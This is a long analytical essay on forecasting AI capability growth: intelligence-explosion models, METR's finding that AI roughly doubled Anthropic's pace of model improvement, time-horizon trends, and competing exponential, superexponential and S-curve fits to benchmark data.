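The condition r > 1 also appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) and in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which considers it plausible that r is above one but finds the evidence inconclusive.

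If r is only slightly above one, progress may accelerate gradually. With the values in the top row and a first doubling of six months, progress takes nearly seven years to become ten times as fast, and algorithms have to improve ten-billion-fold along the way. Even with r below one, when the loop can't sustain itself, a lab could see progress speed up a lot and stay faster for a long time. Suppose automation raises research effort tenfold overnight, with the values in the bottom row. Progress speeds up 2.5-fold and then slows with each doubling, but it returns to its old pace only after algorithms have improved 10,000-fold.

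These calculations assume that AI researchers never run short of chips for experiments. Suppose instead that R = 2/(1/L + 1/E), where L is research labour and E is experimental compute. If L and E both start at 1, R also starts at 1, and adding labour without adding compute can at most double R.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out the general case using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion looks at least possible. If it is below one, as in the example, more labour can raise research effort only up to a limit, and an explosion requires a negative μ, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Even a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion, which seems unlikely. The paper's two ways of modelling research gave opposite answers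 about whether labour can replace compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including data, training compute, and people for the parts of research that AI can't do.

### An S-curve for automation, with no ceiling on capability

The pure loop begins only when AI does all the research. Kwa modelled the stage before that in February 2026, when AI does part of it. He simplified the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model with 33 parameters, down to eight. With A for software efficiency and μ for the difficulty of finding ideas, as above, his equations are

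dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−μ)

f = σ(v(log(CA) − log E₅₀)).

Here L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. CA is effective compute, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute, and v controls how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, and that AI's share of the work never delays them. When f, the fraction of tasks AI can do, is 50%, researchers can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and at 99% they can put in a hundred times as much.

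Software efficiency has no ceiling, even though the automated share follows an S-curve that levels off at 100%. The second equation is equivalent to f/(1 − f) = (CA/E₅₀)^v, so as f approaches 100%, the labour multiplier 1/(1 − f) keeps growing as a power of effective compute.

Kwa put the automated share, f, between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He assumed that software efficiency was then improving fivefold a year and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on v. With the middle values, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), AI would reach 99% in September 2031. Kwa's simulations, in which growth in compute and staff later slows, give a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation. In most of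 them, software efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-million-fold by 2035.

None of this requires a self-sustaining loop, because outside growth in compute and staff keeps progress going and automation adds to it. If compute and human labour stayed fixed, the growth rate of A near full automation would be proportional to A^(αv−μ), so the loop would accelerate only if αv were greater than μ. In Kwa's ranges it is not, since αv is at most 0.23 and μ is at least 0.3.

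The date depends most on μ and v. Even a μ of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034, and Kwa found that the median moved past 2036 only with both harder ideas and slower automation. But his parameter values are educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier data, because AI did little research before 2025. The assumption that automation follows a logistic curve is equally hard to check.

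### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the November 2026 assessment cited in reply to Naam, METR looked for the effect of AI research inside a leading lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

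Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the overall judgment on trust.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices, such as different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well.

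When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration isn't real.

Another possibility is that capability jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then kept growing at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Capability may also have both jumped and started growing faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the data quite well.

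Taking the redacted evidence into account, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it may not carry over to more complex work.

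METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had probably mattered in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and use it to update their forecasts.

For now, AI is mostly speeding up human researchers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's report as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. METR also found no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. One year of steeper growth could come from either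 a one-time boost from better tools or the start of a self-sustaining loop. Later years would show the difference, because a self-sustaining loop would keep making the line steeper.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

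Her calculation starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows at its old rate g_C, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor x that satisfies

g_C + x·g_A = 2(g_C + g_A), so x = 2 + g_C/g_A.

x is 3 if the two factors used to contribute equally, and 2.6 with the rates in Kwa's model. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

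She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. This range depends heavily on the assumed exponent for labour, which is a half. It would be 8 to 27 with an exponent of a third, and about 3 to 5 with two-thirds.

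Finally, Cotra assumes that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring and compute growth used to offset this, but the number of human staff still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the doubled pace. She thinks the required uplift may have risen to about tenfold after several months, but calls this very uncertain.

A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher does ten days of work per calendar day, which no amount of hiring can achieve. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at about 12-fold on average, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. But staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, according to Brinsa, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

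Tenfold is also far above what Kwa's February model predicts. With his middle values, the labour multiplier reaches only about 2.3 by early November 2026, and even his fastest settings give about 5. His multiplier works like extra staff, which helps less than extra speed. Either automation has moved much faster than Kwa assumed, or Cotra's chain overstates the uplift.

Cotra mainly concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her figures also give a reason for caution, because if a tenfold labour uplift only doubles the pace of progress, doubling it again would take a hundredfold uplift in total if the same relationship holds, and more if ideas get harder to find.

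Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore considers each link in the loop separately. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had expected. But he has only slightly raised his estimate of how much extra labour adds to total research effort, because a shortage of compute may still limit experiments. He also thinks research effort improves AI a bit more than he had believed. He sees evidence for accelerating progress but thinks it "could still go either way".

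### Does the time horizon have to become infinite?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI Futures Model, has a separate argument for superexponential growth. It wrote that if AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, "the trend must shoot to infinity in finite time". An exponential curve can't do this, because its horizon is finite on every date.

A modest acceleration is enough. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10% less than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

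T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all the doublings fit into three years. The table again starts from a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Horizon | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 working years | July 2029 | September 2028 |
| 125 working years | start of September 2030 | February 2029 |
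| 100,000 working years | July 2033 | August 2029 |
| infinite | never | November 2029 |

Another argument from the group describes how an AI of finite ability could reach an infinite time horizon. Suppose a person's performance after working for time t is b + mt and an AI's is B + Mt. The AI starts ahead (B > b), but the person improves faster (m > M) and catches up at t = (B − b)/(m − M), which corresponds to the time horizon. If M rises steadily towards m, the denominator shrinks to zero and the horizon grows hyperbolically. Once M equals m, the person never catches up, even though B and M are both finite.

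A physicist who commented on the group's post rejected the idea of an infinite horizon, arguing that any finite system has a finite horizon, however large. He also thought AI could be superhuman without an infinite horizon. If a software engineer works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time writing software, the longest task one person can finish takes ten years. An exponential trend passes that length even if its growth rate never rises. He added that chess programs have long since beaten every grandmaster, though their ratings are still finite.

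He also doubted that the lines in the comparison should be straight. He reads the evidence as showing that extra computing time helps AI less and less and eventually stops helping. If an AI's performance levels off while a person's keeps rising, the person always catches up and the horizon stays finite. But he expects human performance to level off too. In that case, an AI with a higher ceiling could stay ahead forever, and its horizon would be infinite even though both ceilings are finite.

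His stronger example is a job that needs unlimited resources, such as moving an ever larger number of blocks. Neither a person nor any other finite system can finish every task of that kind, so beyond some length there is no human performance to compare with. The claim that the horizon must become infinite is therefore too strong, because whether it does depends partly on which tasks the measure includes.

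Even if the horizon becomes infinite, it could grow exponentially for years before its doublings get shorter. A forecast depends on whether they get shorter before the horizon reaches the threshold L. Kwa points out that changing this assumption alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The group now relies less on the metric. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people strongly disagree about superexponential growth and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. They now also base forecasts on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, the method they prefer.

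## Can the data so far tell the curves apart?

A logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential until capability reaches about half its ceiling, because before that the two differ by less than the typical measurement error. Exponential and superexponential growth are also hard to tell apart.

### One doubling at the inflection point

The logistic is K/(1 + u), where u = (K/h₀ − 1)e^(−rt). Early on, u is much larger than 1, so the logistic is close to the exponential K/u. The ratio of the exponential to the logistic is 1 + 1/u. At the inflection point u is 1, so the exponential has reached K while the logistic is at half its ceiling, K/2, and the two curves differ by only one doubling.

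The table shows how the gap opens if the horizon initially doubles every 3.6 months.

| Time from the inflection point | Logistic | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4 months before | 10% of K | 11% of K | 1.1 |
| 5.7 months before | 25% of K | 33% of K | 1.3 |
| at the inflection point | 50% of K | 100% of K | 2 |
| 5.7 months after | 75% of K | 300% of K | 4 |
| 11.4 months after | 90% of K | 900% of K | 10 |

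In practice the gap is even harder to see, because an exponential fitted to the data has a lower growth rate, which hides part of the slowdown. For nine error-free measurements of the logistic, spaced 3.6 months apart and ending at the inflection point, the best straight line through the logarithms has a doubling time of 4.0 months instead of 3.6. The last measurement is only 20% below that line.

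METR's measurement errors are much larger than that. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. METR (2026) reported that adding tasks lowered the upper bound from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, again had a wide interval, which Cotra (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

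Fitting a trend through many systems averages out some of this error, but not errors that grow along the trend, which can create or hide a bend. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less. A 20% reduction is as large as the whole bend in the nine-point example.

Estimates of the ceiling are more fragile still. If g is the current growth rate, the logistic's growth formula g = r(1 − h/K) rearranges to

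K = h/(1 − g/r).

If the growth rate has fallen 2% from its early value when the horizon reaches 40 hours, the implied ceiling is 2,000 hours. If it has fallen 20%, the implied ceiling is 200 hours, and if it hasn't fallen, no ceiling is implied. The 95% interval on METR's original doubling time extended more than 15% above and below the estimate, so an error of that size in the growth rate would not be unusual.

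METR says it did not fit a logistic to its time horizons partly because, with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". It also says it has seen no sign of the exponential slowing. The data do rule out some curves, since for systems released between 2019 and March 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola.

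Epidemiologists have the same problem with the peak of an outbreak. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (PNAS, 2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases. They couldn't tell from a slowdown in new cases when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to cause one. Their forecasts were reliable for a short time, but then the range widened extremely fast, even with error-free artificial data. They concluded that forecasters can give only probabilities for the different outcomes. Epidemiologists at least know that an epidemic must end when it runs out of people to infect, whereas AI forecasters don't know whether capability has a ceiling within reach.

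### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

A Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested four curves on the results of METR's individual tasks. It combines METR's two steps, estimating the horizons and fitting the trend, in one model. The model uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts students and exam questions on one scale. As in the ECI, each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

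Ability then follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means exponential growth in hours. The estimated doubling time for the straight line was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

The analyst estimated how well each of the four fitted curves predicts results left out of the fit, summing the log probabilities it gives those results. The totals differed by at most about six points. Each total has a standard error, so this gap is weaker evidence than it would be if the totals were exact, and it shrank to about three points when the analyst added METR's older data. The analyst concluded that all four curves fit equally well, but turning such scores into weights takes a further step.

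The forecasts differ far more than the fits. These are the average dates at which AI reaches each threshold with 50% reliability, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Curve for ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
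| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the nearer threshold ten months apart and the farther one more than two and a half years apart, while the S-curve never reaches either.

The power law could have fit either accelerating or slowing growth, and the data favoured acceleration. This is evidence against growth that has been slowing all along, but not against an S-curve in ability, which also accelerates until its inflection point and can therefore match the recent trend.

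The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. A singularity date taken from this fit would therefore come almost entirely from the prior.

One of the METR staff who replied in the comments pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The analyst refitted the curves to all the data and again found similar scores. Adding the older systems made a kink visible around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve follows well.

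Estimates of 80% horizons differed more. The reanalysis distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random from those of the same length. Both have the same 50% horizon, but unusually hard tasks lower the 80% horizon for a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while the reanalysis gave 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random one.

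A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and also preferred the random-task definition, but got 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected the difference came from tasks for which researchers had only estimated how long a human would take. Errors in those estimates make tasks of the same nominal length look more varied in difficulty than they are.

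This dispute affects the dates as much as the choice of curve does. With the straight line, AI reaches month-long tasks at 80% reliability in February 2029 under the average-difficulty definition and in October 2030 under the random-task one. Switching to the quadratic under the average-difficulty definition moves the date by only a year.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Leaving out individual results mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps, since results from earlier and later systems remain in the fit. A forecaster needs to know how well the curve extends beyond the last measurement. To test this, Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, checked its predictions against later results, then added one more observation and repeated. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

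Epoch AI used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the benchmark WeirdML. Three of the eight curves consist of straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line that allows a single break. The other five bend upwards: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

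On every measure except WeirdML, progress had sped up compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Its rankings could also easily change. It counted a curve among the best if removing a small part of the data would put that curve ahead of the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of trials.

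A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on the benchmark's conditions, which give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably. The three measures that accelerated focus on easily checked work in programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be narrower than it looks.

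None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and Epoch AI constrained the five upward-bending ones so that they couldn't slow down. The comparison can therefore show that progress sped up, but not that an unbounded curve fits the data better than a saturating one. Ge and colleagues did fit a logistic, and the next section examines their results.

The acceleration in METR's horizons is evidence against a single logistic in hours over the whole period, because a logistic's percentage growth rate only falls. It is not evidence against a logistic in the logarithm of hours or in the ECI, because those curves get steeper on those scales until they are halfway to the ceiling.

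Adding a logistic to the comparison might not have settled much, because six months is a short test. Suppose the horizon follows a logistic with a ceiling ten times its current level, and is now doubling every four months. Extending that pace for six months would overshoot the logistic by only 8%.

### A change of scale can remove a ceiling

Whether progress seems to level off also depends on what the chart measures. Suppose the horizon, h hours, doubles every 3.6 months and the slope β in METR's success formula is 1. The success rate on one-hour tasks is then h/(h + 1).

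| Months since the horizon was one hour | Horizon | Doublings since one hour | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10.8 | 7.5 minutes | −3 | 11% |
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 10.8 | 8 hours | 3 | 89% |
| 21.6 | 64 hours | 6 | 98% |

The second column grows exponentially, the third is a straight line, and the fourth is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. All three describe the same systems. For any measure y with a ceiling K, ln(y/(K − y)) has no ceiling, and it is a straight line if y follows a logistic curve.

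Any such conversion preserves order, so the horizon passes a threshold on the same day on every scale. But it changes which curves look simple. Giving a straight line and an S-curve equal weight on a plot of success rates therefore produces a different forecast from doing so on a plot of log horizons. Readers can interpret the weights only if the forecaster says which quantity the curves describe.

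On Nguyen and Fithian's scale, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a horizon that doubled at a constant pace in hours would have climbed the scale slowly through that range and faster afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in hours, but they describe it as an entirely empirical finding because the method for estimating horizons doesn't use release dates.

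### Too few long tasks

The shortage of long tasks in METR's suite most affects the newest measurements, which are the ones that would show a slowdown. Even in the enlarged suite, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

A few tasks can change a horizon estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes, or 40% less, on the private tasks alone. METR traced nearly all of the difference to a handful of public tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of those tasks.

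The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of success curve. Reasonable alternatives to METR's logistic regression lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Errors in estimating task length probably push the newest horizons too high. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the tasks estimated to be longest are often shorter than their estimates. One rough correction lowered frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. This bias grows towards the end of the trend, so it could hide a real slowdown.

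Other corrections go the opposite way. METR bases human times mainly on successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time stayed stable in that analysis, but ErnestScribbler did not test whether stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks. If they did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and correcting them could change the doubling time.

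METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI systems did worse where judgment mattered. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer tasks keeps a suite from running out of tasks hard enough for new systems, but it doesn't show whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

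### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark performance mostly doesn't carry over to real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with how AI performs on work inside OpenAI and Google. On 1 September 2026, the best AI system had an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 12 minutes for OpenAI (1/133 of the extrapolated figure) and 9 minutes for Google (1/177).

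When he uses the same AI model on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project team, gives ratios of 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the METR trend predicts.

The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and the OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives some of the success rates. Between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

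METR's success formula turns these rates into rough horizons. The table takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his estimate of the level looks reasonable. But the slow growth depends on the 80% standard. At 50%, the real-work horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizons are also less certain, because they lie far below the two ranges and depend heavily on the slope of the curve between those ranges.

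Changes in the tasks given to agents may have distorted the growth rate. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rising success rates. Researchers who trust their agents more may also hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would make growth look slower than it is. Success also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

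The measured horizon also depends on how success is defined. For an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A horizon that counts only unaided work will therefore be much shorter than one that allows occasional help.

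METR's documentation gives reasons to expect part of the gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. An hour on METR's suite may therefore correspond to much less than an hour of an OpenAI researcher's work. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

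One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure for his comparison. He converts ECI scores to get his long horizons, so a small error in a score becomes a large error in hours. METR's older suite also can't be used to check the conversion above 16 hours.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best system from any developer, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the same model on both sides.

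The remaining objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were impossible as described, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Under METR's formula with β between 0.8 and 1, that shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of four to six. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would shrink much less, so it would be a fairer basis for the comparison.

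Even if Naam's ratios are right, they aren't evidence of a ceiling. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would delay every milestone by 18 months without changing the shape of the curve. A widening gap would mean capability is growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, but his evidence for a widening gap covers only four months.

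## What happened when an S-curve was fitted to AI time horizons?

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. Their fitted S-curve had already passed its inflection point. Less than two weeks later, METR published a time horizon more than three times the curve's ceiling. That result refutes the ceiling they fitted, but S-curves with much higher ceilings remain possible.

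### The curve and its ceiling

METR had tested 28 models on its original 170 tasks. Ge and colleagues kept the 15 that were state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function. This is the logistic curve from the first section, with γ as its ceiling. They chose the three parameters that minimised the squared error in h, measured in minutes. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025.

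METR had reached a different answer. According to Ge and colleagues, METR reported in an appendix to its paper that a fitted logistic had its inflection point far in the future, but gave no figures to support this. The two teams also used different data. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, covered 11 frontier models and came out in March 2025, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet but before the other four of the five newest models in the later fit.

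A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date roughly indicates the ceiling. On the original tasks, METR put OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, from July, at 109 minutes. The ceiling should therefore be around 190 to 220 minutes. A curve with the published inflection date, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early growth rate of 0.8% a day comes within about ten minutes of the time horizons of all five frontier models from 2025. The examples below use this reconstructed curve.

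### A product of two technologies

Ge and colleagues knew that a good fit alone couldn't establish a plateau, so they also proposed a reason for one. They suggest that the underlying language models improved exponentially until scaling them became too expensive. Training models to reason before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then kept overall progress going. Their second model multiplies the two contributions:

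h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂R).

Base capability (B) and reasoning capability (R) each follow their own S-curve over time, and R counts only for models trained to reason. The fit put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The second date is more than six months after the newest model in the data, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

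The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler case, in which capability is the product of several identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows more and more slowly between the first and the last, and then levels off.

The growth rate of σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which starts near 1 and falls to 0. Growth rates add when curves are multiplied, so the product's growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet levelled off. Suppose each of three technologies would double the horizon once a year on its own, and their inflection points are six years apart.

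| Period | Technologies still growing | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first inflection point | 3 | 4 months |
| Between the first and second | 2 | 6 months |
| Between the second and third | 1 | 12 months |
| After the third | 0 | growth stops |

The doubling times are those well away from the inflection points, where one period blends into the next.

Growth in this simplified model can only slow down, because each technology's contribution to the growth rate only falls. But in METR's data, horizons have doubled much faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, so the theorem can't explain the recent acceleration. The model with base and reasoning capability can explain it, because the reasoning term adds almost nothing at first and then starts to multiply the horizon.

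The plateau is an assumption of the model, because each S-curve has a ceiling and so does the product of a fixed number of them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is "baked into" their model and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep progress going. They leave it to others to judge whether one is likely. They also say that substantial work is still needed to validate their assumption that the technologies' effects multiply, and that progress really has more than two causes.

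### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, with time horizons measured in minutes. The error was 27.37 for their single S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes, so the S-curve appears to fit much better.

But the two fits minimised different errors. METR's regression minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counted equally at any length. The S-curve minimised squared error in minutes, the same measure Ge and colleagues used to compare the fits. The S-curve also has three parameters, while the exponential has two. An exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never have a larger error than the best exponential when both minimise the same error on the same data.

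Squared error in minutes also gives old models almost no influence on the fit. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon, for example, at two seconds. The table compares METR's horizons with the reconstructed S-curve.

| Model | Measured horizon | S-curve | Miss in minutes | Miss as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 0.03 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 5.1 | 17 |
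| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 64 minutes | 8 | 1.15 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 84 minutes | 10 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 minutes | 166 minutes | 7 | 1.04 |

The S-curve's estimate is off by a factor of 17 for GPT-4 and by 12% for o3. The GPT-4 error counts only a quarter as much as the o3 error when errors are measured in squared minutes, but over 600 times as much when they are measured in squared logarithms. The S-curve fitted in minutes therefore mostly describes time horizons in 2025.

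Logarithms suit these data better because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Ge and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, but because the second interval is 42 times as wide, a fit in minutes that allowed for measurement error would give GPT-4 about 1,800 times as much weight as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

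A forecaster could reasonably give recent models more weight, since the trend may have changed and GPT-2 has little to do with how labs build AI today. But they can do that by dropping the old models and still fitting the logarithms of the time horizons.

A fairer comparison is to fit both curves by minimising squared error in minutes. METR's January 2026 release gives horizons on the original tasks for eight of the 15 models, from GPT-4 onwards. When both curves are fitted to those eight, the typical miss is about 7 minutes for the S-curve and about 10 for the exponential, so the S-curve still fits better, but by only three minutes and with an extra parameter.

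The data also constrain the ceiling weakly. Raising it to about 340 minutes and moving the inflection point to November 2025 increase the typical error for these eight models by only about half a minute.

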